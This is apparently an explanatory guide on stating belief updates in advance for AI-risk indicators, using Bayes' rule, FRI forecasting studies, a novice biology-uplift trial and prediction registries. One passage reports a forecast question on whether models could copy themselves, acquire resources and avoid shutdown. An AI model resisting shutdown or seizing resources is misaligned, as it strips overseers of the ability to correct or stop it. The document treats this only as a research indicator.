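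In symbols, with E for the result and a vertical bar for "given":

P(F|E) / P(not F|E) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(E|F) / P(E|not F)]

A probability of 30 percent means odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or 0.43. If a model reaches the threshold, the analyst multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio of 4 and gets 1.71. She converts the new odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, which gives 1.71 / 2.71, or 0.63. If no model reaches the threshold, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25, so her odds fall to 0.11 and her probability to 0.10.

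The likelihood ratio distinguishes disagreement about the starting probability from disagreement about the strength of the evidence, which people often confuse. A colleague who starts at 5 percent and accepts the ratio of 4 should go to 17 percent if a model reaches 40 hours. His probability will still be far from the analyst's, but they agree on how strong the evidence is. Another colleague may share the analyst's 30 percent but expect long horizons in 2027 whether or not research is about to be automated. His ratio is 1, so the result should not change his probability.

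The second of these positions is easy to overlook when an analyst asks only whether a result fits the hypothesis. A 40-hour horizon fits fast automation very well, but it is evidence for fast automation only to the extent that it would be surprising otherwise. The analyst's 0.2 therefore matters as much as her 0.8.

### Why the updates must average out

The analyst can also use her estimates to calculate how likely the threshold is to be met. She gives F a 30 percent chance of being true, and she thinks the threshold has an 80 percent chance of being met if F is true and a 20 percent chance if F is false. The overall probability is therefore (0.30 × 0.80) + (0.70 × 0.20) = 0.38. So she expects her probability for F to rise to 0.63 with probability 0.38 and to fall to 0.10 with probability 0.62. The average, weighted by those probabilities, is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, the same as her starting probability.

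Multiplying the probability of a result by the probability of F given that result gives the probability that F and that result both occur. Adding these products over every possible result always gives the probability of F.

An indicator that can raise a belief must therefore also be able to lower it. Suppose the analyst had registered 63 percent if a model reaches the threshold and 30 percent if none does. Her expected belief at the end of 2027 would then be 43 percent, so she should already hold 43 percent today. This mistake is easy to make if you think of a warning indicator as a smoke alarm and learn nothing from its silence. The fall can be small when the indicator is unlikely to fire. If it has a 5 percent chance of firing and would raise her belief from 30 to 60 percent, its failure to fire need only lower her belief to a little over 28 percent.

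Readers can also use the rule to check an entry. In the sabotage example, the analyst planned to move from 30 percent to 50 percent if a model reached the threshold, and to 22 percent if none did. Those figures are consistent only if she thought there was about a 29 percent chance that a model would reach the threshold, given that the institute published results. If she had said elsewhere that this was more likely than not, at least one of her numbers would be wrong.

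The same rule limits how likely a confident person can think a large change in their estimate is. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1 percent chance can't consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later raising that estimate above 1 percent. A 10 percent chance of holding a 1 percent estimate already accounts for the full 0.1 percent.

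### The months before the window closes

People will usually ask the analyst for her view before the window closes. If no model has reached 40 hours by 30 June 2027, she will already have learned something.

The simplest assumption is that the event has the same chance of happening on any day, given that it hasn't happened yet. The probability of six months without the event is then the square root of the probability of a full year without it, which is √0.2, or 0.45, if F is true and √0.8, or 0.89, if F is false. The likelihood ratio of six months without the event is therefore 0.5, which lowers her odds from 0.43 to 0.21 and her probability to about 18 percent. On the same assumption, her probability would be 23 percent at the end of March and 13 percent at the end of September, before reaching 10 percent in December.

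The analyst has reason to doubt that assumption, because horizons have been growing. At the faster pace from METR's record, a model would reach the threshold between late June and October, so she would expect roughly no reported crossing until June whether or not F is true. Suppose only a quarter of the chance falls in the first half of the year. The probability of no reported crossing in that half is then 0.80 if F is true and 0.95 if it is false, and her probability for F should still be 27 percent at midyear. An author who plans to answer questions before the deadline should register a timetable of this kind. She should also count the lack of a reported crossing as evidence only while METR is testing models. If METR tests none for six months, the lack of a report tells her about its workload, not about F.

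### When the outcome is void

So far the analyst has assumed that the window must end in a yes or a no. Her entry also allows for a void outcome, and METR's tasks have already proved too easy for the best models once. She therefore divides the probabilities three ways:

| Result | Probability if F is true | Probability if F is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in F afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
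| A model reaches the threshold | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.63 |
| No model reaches it | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Void | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 0.52 |

The overall chances of the three results are 0.285, 0.57 and 0.145, and the weighted average of the beliefs is again 0.30. A void outcome raises her belief from 30 percent to 52 percent, even without a usable measurement that year, because a test is more likely to break down when models are improving quickly. If she treated "void" as "no news", she would ignore that evidence.

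In the sabotage entry a void outcome left the analyst's belief unchanged. The cause she had in mind there was a loss of funding, which is about equally likely whether or not AI models are dangerous. The METR entry can become void for either kind of reason, so she splits the last row. She gives a 21 percent chance, if F is true, that METR's only values of 40 hours or more will be ones it marks as unreliable because models have outgrown its tasks, and a 6 percent chance if F is false. That is a ratio of 3.5, and it would take her to 60 percent. She gives METR a 4 percent chance of publishing too little for some unrelated reason, in either case, and that would leave her at 30. She can now complete the entry:

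- **Intended update:** from 30 percent to 63 percent if a model reaches the threshold; to 8 percent if none does; to 60 percent if the outcome is void because models have outgrown METR's tasks; no change if it is void for any other reason.

A saturated test shifts her belief almost as far as a hit does. She could have assigned both results the same shift, but she trusts the unreliable values from a saturated test slightly less. If she is wrong about that, readers can find exactly which number was wrong.

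### Choosing indicators by expected change

The likelihood ratio alone is a poor guide to which of several indicators an author should choose. The analyst had considered a second indicator, that METR's staff would find at least one AI-designed evaluation useful. Suppose she gives this a 30 percent chance within the year if F is true and a 3 percent chance if F is false. The likelihood ratio is 10, and the event would raise her belief in F to 81 percent. But she sees only an 11 percent chance of the event, and its absence would lower her belief only to 24 percent. On average, this indicator would move her belief by 11 percentage points, while the time horizon, with a yes-or-no result and a ratio of only 4, would move it by 25.

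The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting, has built its work on AI risk around a measure of this kind, which it calls the value of information. Call the claim at stake U. For each possible result r of an indicator question, the measure takes

P(U|r) × log[P(U|r) / P(U)] + P(not U|r) × log[P(not U|r) / P(not U)]

and then averages these figures over the results, weighting each by its probability. The expression is zero if the result changes nothing, and it grows with the size of the update. Rosenberg and colleagues used logarithms because many of their forecasters gave very low probabilities, and they thought a move from 0.1 to 0.2 percent often meant more than one from 15 to 18. They then divided the value by its maximum, which is the value of being told outright whether U will happen. The analyst's time horizon gets 27 percent of the maximum, and the AI-designed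 evaluation gets 12.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the measure to test a way of finding good indicators. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters (generalists with an outstanding forecasting record) to name events that would shift their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each event was supposed to have at least a 10 percent chance of happening, either outright or given an earlier event in the same chain. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight forecasters estimated how likely each event was and what they would think the extinction risk was if it did or didn't happen.

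The team then compared some of these interview questions with the AI questions that drew the most forecasters on two public platforms. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. The best of them asks whether AI systems will take away basic powers from many people in some country, for instance by keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year. It scored 3.55 percent of the maximum, compared with 0.28 percent for the best question from the platforms.

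This is encouraging for the method, but the evidence is limited. Only eight people made the comparison, all fairly sceptical about AI risk, and they made many of their forecasts very quickly. The platforms had also never tried to find informative questions, since people there forecast on whatever interests them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series on the forecasting platform, now lets anyone forecast the extinction question and four of FRI's most informative nearer-term indicators, as well as the extinction question conditional on each indicator.

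### The strongest near-term question

In FRI's other study, Rosenberg and colleagues looked for indicators that would bring opponents closer together. In April and May 2023 they recruited 22 people who disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, gave a median probability of 0.1 percent. The eleven concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and similar people, gave a median of 25 percent. The participants debated for eight weeks and helped produce about 250 ideas for indicators. They then made quick forecasts on 33 questions and more careful ones on four.

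For each question, participants gave the chance of a yes and the probability of catastrophe after a yes. The researchers then used the averaging rule to calculate the probability after a no. Some events would change beliefs a lot but had little value as indicators because they were unlikely. If AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic's probability of catastrophe would rise from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, but sceptics gave this about a 0.25 percent chance of happening. Six questions had no value to the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4 percent a year. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. An author can register such a question, but she then depends on those people having found good indicators of their own.

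The question that did most to reduce disagreement was whether, by 31 December 2030, METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude that the best AI models could devise strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down when operating in the wild. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance and would raise their estimate of AI risk from 0.1 to 1 percent if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25 percent chance and would keep their estimate of AI risk at 25 percent if it happened, but lower it to about 23 percent if it didn't. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the concerned group's two updated estimates don't quite average to the original 25 percent, but they don't have to, because each median can come from a different person.

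The median sceptic treated the finding as about ten times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that was not, while the median concerned participant treated it as no evidence at all. The concerned participants' reasons help explain their median. Some thought the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner, others thought it would show that evaluators were good enough to catch the danger in time, and a few thought the two effects might cancel out. One sceptic objected that a model might have all three abilities only very weakly and that people would respond with stronger safeguards.

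One pair's forecasts show how little the answer would settle. The sceptic, called Blake in the study, started at 0.2 percent, and the concerned participant, called Yael, started at 22.9 percent. Yael gave the finding a 31.5 percent chance and would move to 30.5 percent if it came and 19.4 percent if it didn't. Blake would hardly move in either case. A positive finding would widen the gap between them to about 30 points, and its absence would narrow the gap to about 19. The researchers expected the question to remove, on average, about 5 percent of the disagreement, or roughly one point, mostly because Yael's estimate would fall if the finding didn't come.

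The deadline is still four years away, so nobody can yet say whether the participants will update as they forecast. The question also doesn't cover partial findings, such as a model that can acquire resources and copy itself but can't avoid shutdown. Participants can still calculate how much to update in the meantime if no evaluator reaches the full conclusion. If none had done so by the end of 2026, nearly halfway through the period, Yael's estimate would fall only from 22.9 to about 21 percent, assuming a constant rate of arrival. McCaslin and colleagues suggest following up from 2030, when the questions from their own study begin to fall due, to see whether forecasters update as they said they would.

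In the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the researchers say they had hoped for stronger questions. They add that people who disagree this much probably can't expect any single question to bring them together, because if they could, they would already disagree less. The median participant's own best question got about 5 percent of the maximum value among the concerned and about 10 percent among the sceptics. The analyst's 27 percent looks very high by comparison. This is partly because her claim will be settled in 2030 and theirs in 2100, so an indicator in 2027 should be more informative about hers. But she might also take the difference as a sign that 0.8 and 0.2 are too far apart.

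### Counting the same evidence twice

The analyst may register several indicators. She can combine them by multiplying their likelihood ratios only if the results are independent given whether F is true. Suppose a second organisation also tests models on long software tasks, and its threshold, taken alone, has the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If both thresholds are met and she multiplies her odds by 4 twice, her probability of F rises to 87 percent.

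But the two tests have much in common, so a model that does well on one will usually do well on the other. Suppose that once a model has met the first threshold, it has a 95 percent chance of meeting the second if F is true and an 80 percent chance if F is false. The second likelihood ratio is then only about 1.2, so her probability for F should rise from 63 percent to 67 percent, and the other 20 points come from counting the same evidence twice.

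FRI's participants did not forecast combinations of events. FRI acknowledges in its summary that the events are probably correlated, since AI is more likely to write and deploy AI in a world where METR finds power-seeking in AI models. Nobody can therefore add up the participants' updates if several of the indicators fire by 2030. An author with two indicators can avoid this problem by registering an update for each of the four combinations. This is a good reason to use fewer indicators, since five would have 32 combinations.

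### Hypotheses nobody listed

F could be false in several ways, and the analyst's 0.2 is an average over them. If progress slows down, a 40-hour horizon is very unlikely. If agents become excellent at long tasks but remain poor judges of what is worth doing, it is likely. There may also be explanations she hasn't thought of, and her calculation can't give those any weight.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that this kind of ignorance matters more in AI risk than randomness does, and that a single probability doesn't show it. Its example is a die that has a star on one face and may have one on each of three others, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 and at most 4 in 6. CSET proposes reporting both figures, calling the lower one "belief" and the upper one "plausibility".

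The analyst can borrow the idea by asking how far her 0.2 might be off. If Naam is right that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in real research, a long horizon is quite likely even without fast automation, and 0.4 would be a better number. She would then go to 46 percent after a hit. With 0.1, she would go to 77 percent. If no model reaches the threshold, she ends up between 9 and 13 percent with any of these numbers (ignoring void outcomes). Her estimate after a miss therefore depends much less on the number she chooses than her estimate after a hit, which is the result people would call a warning. She should still register one number for each result, since a range from 46 to 77 would let her choose afterwards, but she can publish the range beside it to show how much she trusts the number.

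Another person's way of dividing up the problem may reveal a missing hypothesis. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* observes that people often disagree because they see the world differently, rather than because they assign different probabilities within the same view of it. It suggests taking someone else's breakdown of a question and filling in one's own probabilities. If a colleague divides the future by how much companies spend on computing, the analyst could try his breakdown and see whether she still gets 0.8 and 0.2.

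Events during FRI's study suggest how much forecasts tied to a single indicator can leave out. Six of the eleven concerned participants lowered their forecasts over the two months, and three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after OpenAI released GPT-4. The group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, a bigger fall than its median forecasts implied for seven years without a finding of self-replicating AI.

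### A result that arrives with its context

The analyst registered what she would believe if she learned only that a model had reached the threshold. When she learns this, she will also learn which model it was, by how much it passed and in which month, and she will have read a year of other news.

The month in which a hit comes can greatly change how far she should update. If the event has a constant chance of arriving, a hit in the first days of January is about seven times as likely if F is true as if it is false, and should move her belief in F to 76 percent. If F is true, the hit would probably have come before late December, so a hit then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and should move her to 44 percent. The 63 percent in her entry is an average over all the dates. She could register separate updates for the two halves of the year, but she doesn't trust the constant-rate assumption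 they would rely on.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a related ambiguity in their own question, which asked for the probability of catastrophe "conditional on" an event. Participants could imagine the event happening with everything else unchanged, or they could imagine the whole world in which it happens. For example, a law on AI might itself reduce the risk, but its passage could also mean that AI had become alarming enough for legislators to act. Most participants seem to have imagined the whole world. That is the right reading for an intended update, because the author will be living in that world when she applies it.

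Two people's registered updates can differ partly because they imagine different versions of the same event. The study raises the possibility that a person who expects dangerous AI will picture an alarming version, such as a model that resists a powerful government, while a sceptic pictures one that barely meets the wording. A precise threshold reduces this problem, which is another reason to specify 40 hours instead of "a very long horizon".

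Some of the context will be real evidence, and the author should then depart from her entry and explain why. But people also react to context that isn't evidence. *Fooling Yourself* (Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants updated their beliefs over ten rounds within a fictional story. In a quarter of cases, they received a clue that they had been told was equally probable whichever answer was true. These clues had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should have had no effect, but they systematically changed people's beliefs. News of an AI test result usually comes with a good story, and with a registered number the author can at least compare her reaction to what she planned.

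### Updates stated before and after a result

*Contingent Belief Updating* (Aina, Amelio and Brütt, 2024) tested whether people update differently when they state the update before seeing the result rather than after. If they handled evidence perfectly, the two updates would be the same. In the experiment, 450 people in the UK learned how many blue and orange balls were in each of two bags. A computer chose a bag by a coin toss and drew a ball from it, and the participants gave the probability that it had chosen bag A. Everyone did this with ten different pairs of bags, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

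A third of the participants saw the ball before answering, and they missed the correct probability by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Another third gave two answers before seeing it, one in case it was blue and one in case it was orange, much as the author of an entry does. They missed by an average of 9.6 points. The last third answered in advance for only one colour and missed by an average of 11.2 points.

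All three groups also updated too little overall, as if they had raised the likelihood ratio to a power α below the correct value of 1. The researchers estimated α at 0.76 for people who had seen the ball, 0.70 for those who answered for both colours and 0.63 for those who answered for one, although the difference between the first two could be due to chance. With an α of 0.70, a hit would move the analyst from 30 percent to 53 percent instead of 63 percent.

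The loss of accuracy depended on the kind of evidence. When a blue ball was as strong a sign of one bag as an orange ball was of the other, people who answered for both colours in advance did about as well as people who had seen the ball. When one colour was more informative than the other, their answers were off by 3.3 points more than those of people who had seen the ball, because they tended to treat the two colours as equally informative. The analyst's first version, with 0.8 and 0.2, was balanced, since a hit multiplied her odds by 4 and a miss divided them by 4. Many warning indicators are unbalanced. For example, if METR's staff find an AI-designed evaluation useful, her odds rise tenfold, but if they don't, her odds fall by only about a quarter.

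These results went against what specialists expected. Before running the experiment, Aina and colleagues asked 38 academic economists to predict the outcome. Just over a third thought answering in advance would make people more accurate, and only one thought it would make them less accurate.

The experiment gives the analyst a reason to calculate her intended updates rather than guess them. Participants knew all the relevant probabilities but combined them incorrectly, and she can use Bayes' rule to avoid that mistake. It also gives her a reason to write down the updates for every possible result side by side, since people who considered only one result did worst. The experiment doesn't help with her main difficulty, choosing the values 0.8 and 0.2, because its participants already knew the probabilities.

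The main reason for stating an update in advance is to guard against explaining away an unwelcome result, but the experiment gave participants no temptation to do that. None of them had predicted blue in public or worked for a company that would suffer if the ball was orange. Aina and colleagues therefore measured the drawbacks of committing early in a setting where it had little benefit. Their finding should also make readers slower to accuse an author of bad faith. Some economists have compared people's answers about imagined and real evidence to detect wishful thinking, but in this experiment the answers differed even though participants had no reason to prefer either color. If the analyst records 63 percent in advance and finds in 2028 that she believes 70, she may simply have found the result harder to imagine than to read about.

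## A worked case: biosecurity forecasts made before a laboratory trial

The real case closest to the analyst's procedure comes from biosecurity, the effort to prevent man-made outbreaks of disease. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, ran a trial to test whether AI models help beginners do laboratory work. Before anyone knew the results, FRI asked 77 forecasters to predict them and to say how various results would change their estimate of the chance of a large outbreak. FRI surveyed the forecasters again after the results were known.

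### The trial

By early 2025, AI models had overtaken experts on written biology tests. A post by one of the trial's authors (METR, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But experts disagreed about how much written advice would help a beginner in a real laboratory, where much of the skill is tacit, meaning it is learned by doing and hard to put into words.

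*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Active Site tested this. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT.) Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone on five tasks for eight weeks. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed all three.

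Active Site registered the trial before the participants started. It registered the detailed analysis plan later, but before the researchers learned who was in which group. The first registration named a statistical test that is unsuitable when very few people succeed, so the later plan replaced it. The researchers also cut the passing mark for the virus task to a fifth of its original value, because limits on the materials they had supplied made the original unrealistic. Hong and colleagues disclose and explain both deviations, which the researchers made without knowing which group they would favour.

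Five (6.6 percent) of the 76 people with only the internet completed the core tasks, compared with four (5.2 percent) of the 77 who also had AI models.

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate advantage. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent. At the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they chose after seeing the data, they estimated that models made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core sequence, with a plausible range from 0.7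 to 2.4. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large advantage, but only weak evidence about a small one.

### Predictions against results

FRI's forecasters were 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these median predictions for the share of participants who would complete the core tasks:

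| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Bad luck among the participants could explain the error in the first column, but not the one in the second. If the true success rate with the internet alone had been 12 percent, the binomial formula gives about a 9 percent chance that five or fewer of 76 people would succeed. For the second column, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people is about one in a million at a true rate of 27 percent, and under 1 percent even at the superforecasters' 16 percent. The lower passing mark for the virus task doesn't explain the forecasters' errors either, because success rates under the original mark could only have been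 the same or lower.

The virologists made the worst predictions, although they knew the work best. Their main error was misjudging how many beginners would succeed with a search engine and some videos. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by only 1.3, which matches Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests that the virologists may have been less wrong about the effect of AI than about how well beginners would do without it.

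Parry and colleagues are cautious about ranking the groups of forecasters. The clearest difference, between the virologists and everyone else in their forecasts for the trial group with models, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, they got the same order more than three-quarters of the time. This is some reason to think that forecasting skill helped more than knowledge of the field, but the evidence comes from a single trial and 17 virologists.

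The registered predictions were wrong but still useful. The METR post calls them "a very useful reference point", and its author thinks the trial was informative partly because it surprised most of the experts and superforecasters.

### The second survey

The forecasters also estimated the chance that in 2028 a human-caused outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least 1 trillion dollars of damage. Their median was 0.3 percent, but a quarter of them put the chance at 0.005 percent or below and a quarter at 1 percent or above.

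Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, a change consistent with a likelihood ratio of about two-thirds. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it, and their median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent.

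A small fall seems about right for this evidence. The question counted accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and a trial on beginners has little bearing on an accident at a professional laboratory or an attack by trained biologists. The nine who raised their forecasts may have had a good reason, since someone who had expected no beginner to finish the core tasks, with or without AI, would have learned that about one in 17 can.

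But the trial may not have caused all of the change. By then, the forecasters had also seen one another's predictions and three months of other news. Their estimates ended up much closer together, which could be because they had seen the same evidence or because they moved towards the group. The size of the fall is also uncertain. The main text of Parry and colleagues' article gives the first median for all 77 people as 0.3 percent, but a footnote appears to give it as 0.2 percent, a difference as large as the whole change.

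Active Site had wanted the first survey to preregister how the forecasters' estimates would change with different results. FRI has not published a comparison of each forecaster's predicted change with the actual one, which would be the natural check. Parry and colleagues report medians and counts for groups, and a longer report does not seem to have followed. Their published conditional forecasts concern a future repeat of the trial, not the one that had just taken place.

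Group medians can't replace the missing comparison, because the median of the actual estimates can match the median of the stated ones even if half the forecasters moved too far and the other half moved in the wrong direction. FRI presumably still has the individual answers for 65 people, so it could publish each person's stated and actual estimates without names.

### Entries for a repeat trial

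The forecasters considered a 2026 repeat of the trial with the same design, tasks and number of participants, but newer models. If the group with models completed the core tasks five times as often as the internet group (25 percent against 5 percent), the forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk would rise about 2.3-fold, from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. If half of the participants succeeded, the median estimate would be 1.3 percent.

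The 0.3 percent in that comparison is also the median that Parry and colleagues give if only 5 percent succeed in the repeat. On that reading, 2.3 measures the gap between a striking result and a dull one, and the likelihood ratio of the striking result against the forecasters' present belief could be different. Their median after the real trial was 0.2 percent, and all three imagined results would raise it. One person with those numbers would be breaking the rule that updates must average out, because every result of the repeat would raise their estimate. But these are medians, so it is possible that no individual forecaster made this mistake.

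The forecasters' median prediction for the group with models was 7 percent in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat. They did not expect a fivefold advantage. A result of 25 percent in 2026 would therefore greatly surprise most of them, but their estimate of outbreak risk would stay below 1 percent. They thought the trial's tasks were much more closely linked to the ability to make an influenza virus than to an outbreak, which also requires someone who wants to cause one.

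A repeat of the same size could also make it hard to judge whether the advantage is fivefold. Suppose 19 of 77 people with models succeed, which is 25 percent. If the true success rate with the internet alone is 5 percent, between one and eight of 76 people will succeed about 97 percent of the time. The advantage would look nineteenfold with one success and little more than twofold with eight. An entry for the repeat should therefore set its threshold on the success rate of the group with models, and state separately what to believe if the internet group does unusually well or badly. It should also cover results between the ones FRI asked about, such as 15 percent.

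Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. Active Site says it is committed to running more trials, and the METR post proposes one about every six months. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year. The post's author considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. If nobody runs a trial with 2026 models, the forecasts for that year will be void.

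*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) presents an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of what participants in the 2025 trial asked the models and what the models answered. The answers were often wrong, so both bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill held the beginners back. The 2026 models gave more accurate advice, which is a reason to expect a result above 7 percent if the trial is repeated. But this doesn't meet any of the registered conditions, because nobody has tested how many beginners succeed with the better advice.

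### The virology threshold of 2025

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) in which a model did meet the threshold. FRI asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then asked how thirteen possible AI capabilities would change their estimates. One was that a model would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, SecureBio's troubleshooting test. Scores on this test depend on the format of the questions.

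The median expert started at 0.3 percent and would go to 1.5 percent if a test in the first quarter of 2026 showed a model at that level. That raises the odds about fivefold, so the experts gave the written test more weight as evidence than the later forecasters gave a fivefold advantage in a real laboratory. The two groups were different people and each set of figures is a median, but the order is odd because laboratory work is surely closer to the danger than a written test is.

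Under the averaging rule, one person with those two numbers could give the threshold at most a 20 percent chance of being met in time. This is consistent with most participants expecting the event after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full study, says in its abstract that the forecasts prompted the researchers to measure the human teams. It reports that models had already crossed the threshold and that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

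Matching a team is harder than beating individual experts. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares o3's score of 44 percent with an average of 22.1 percent for single experts on questions in their own fields. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports 55 to 61 percent for the latest models, so the condition almost certainly still held in the first quarter of 2026.

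By the earlier survey's own figures, the median expert should have moved to 1.5 percent. FRI doesn't seem to have asked these people again, and nobody else has published a record of whether they moved. The closest thing to a check is FRI's first survey on the Active Site trial, which ran in August 2025 or later, at least four months after o3 reached the threshold. The median for 2028 was again 0.3 percent, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The two surveys had different participants, and some in the second may not have known about o3. Still, if biosecurity forecasters in general had made the promised update, the second median would probably have been higher.

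There may have been good reasons not to make it. In a related scenario in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza, the median expert's estimate fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent if companies protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. An expert could fairly say that the world was safer when o3 passed the test than they had imagined.

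The Active Site trial later provided another reason. Its participants could use o3, the model that had matched the best team, and they did no better on the core tasks than people without it. Someone who had given the virology test a likelihood ratio of 5 could have concluded that the ratio was too high. But the survey that produced the 0.3 percent came before the trial's results, so this reasoning can't explain that figure. Because nobody recorded any such reason when o3 passed, readers now can't tell whether the forecasters reconsidered or forgot what they had promised.

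### Judging the two studies as entries

| Field | Forecasts for a repeat of the trial | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Exact success rates, with gaps between them | The best human team's score, not yet measured |
| Window | A repeat in 2026 or 2030 | A test in the first quarter of 2026 |
| Measurement source | Active Site's design, tasks and sample size | SecureBio's test |
| Intended update | Published as group medians | Published as group medians |
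| Public record | Appeared after the first trial's results | Appeared after o3 had met the threshold |

The trial forecasts have the better threshold and source. Anyone who repeats the trial knows how many participants to recruit and what they must do to succeed, and can't easily switch to a more convenient measure afterwards. In the 2025 study, the experts had to imagine how well a top team would do, so two of them could give the same answer while picturing different levels of ability. The 2025 study has the clearer window, but a precise date wasn't enough. The experts stated what they would believe after a test in early 2026, and the event happened almost a year earlier, when nobody had arranged to ask them.

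In both studies, participants estimated numerically how much a result would change their minds. But FRI published only medians, so no named person can be held to an estimate. The forecasts also became public only after the relevant result. The trial predictions came out after the trial had ended, and the virology forecasts came out together with the news about o3. There is no particular reason to doubt FRI's account of the order of events, but readers have to trust it.

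## Registries, timestamps and sealed predictions

FRI could easily have proved that its forecasters made their predictions before the Active Site trial had results. It could have published a short code computed from the file of predictions before the results arrived. Once FRI released the file, anyone could have recomputed the code and checked that it matched the published one.

A good record of a prediction lets a stranger check four things:

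- the text existed by a certain date;
- nobody has changed it since;
- a particular person or organisation wrote it;
- the author did not also write other entries that contradict it.

A timestamp does not prevent an analyst from registering contradictory entries. Suppose the analyst secretly registers two versions of her entry on METR's time horizon. In one, she will go to 63 percent if a model reaches 40 hours, and in the other to 35 percent. In 2028 she can reveal whichever version suits her, and it will be genuine, correctly dated and unaltered.

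A date shows that the text is at least that old, but not that the analyst wrote it before knowing the result. For that, readers have only the declaration in her entry.

### Research registries

Researchers in many fields use the Open Science Framework (OSF). *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues), a protocol for testing AI systems, describes it as a time-stamped public repository. Researchers upload their plan and can keep it hidden until they decide to publish it. When they submit an article, they include a link so that reviewers can compare the plan with the completed study.

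An OSF registration gives good evidence of a prediction's date and wording, because the platform holds the copy. How well it shows authorship depends on how reliably the account identifies its owner. Hidden registrations are weaker evidence that the author made only one prediction, since outsiders can't count them. The standard forms ask about hypotheses and analyses, not beliefs, so the analyst would have to put her intended update in a free-text box. OSF won't decide whether a prediction came true, but her entry already names a judge.

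AsPredicted is a simpler alternative with a short list of questions. Its entries also start out private, so it has the same weakness. The American Economic Association's registry is for randomised trials, so an entry about numbers on METR's website doesn't belong there.

Researchers instead use the Social Science Prediction Platform to collect other people's forecasts of a study's results before those results are known, then check the forecasts against the results. It would have suited FRI's survey on the Active Site trial quite well. Researchers writing such a survey could also ask forecasters how they intend to update their views in response to the results.

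### Forecasting sites

Forecasting sites give more attention to who decides the answer. On Metaculus and Good Judgment Open, staff normally decide whether an event happened. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the question's creator usually decides. Users of Fatebook, a tool for tracking one's own predictions, mark their own answers. An author who uses Manifold or Fatebook therefore needs an outside judge even more than one who uses Metaculus.

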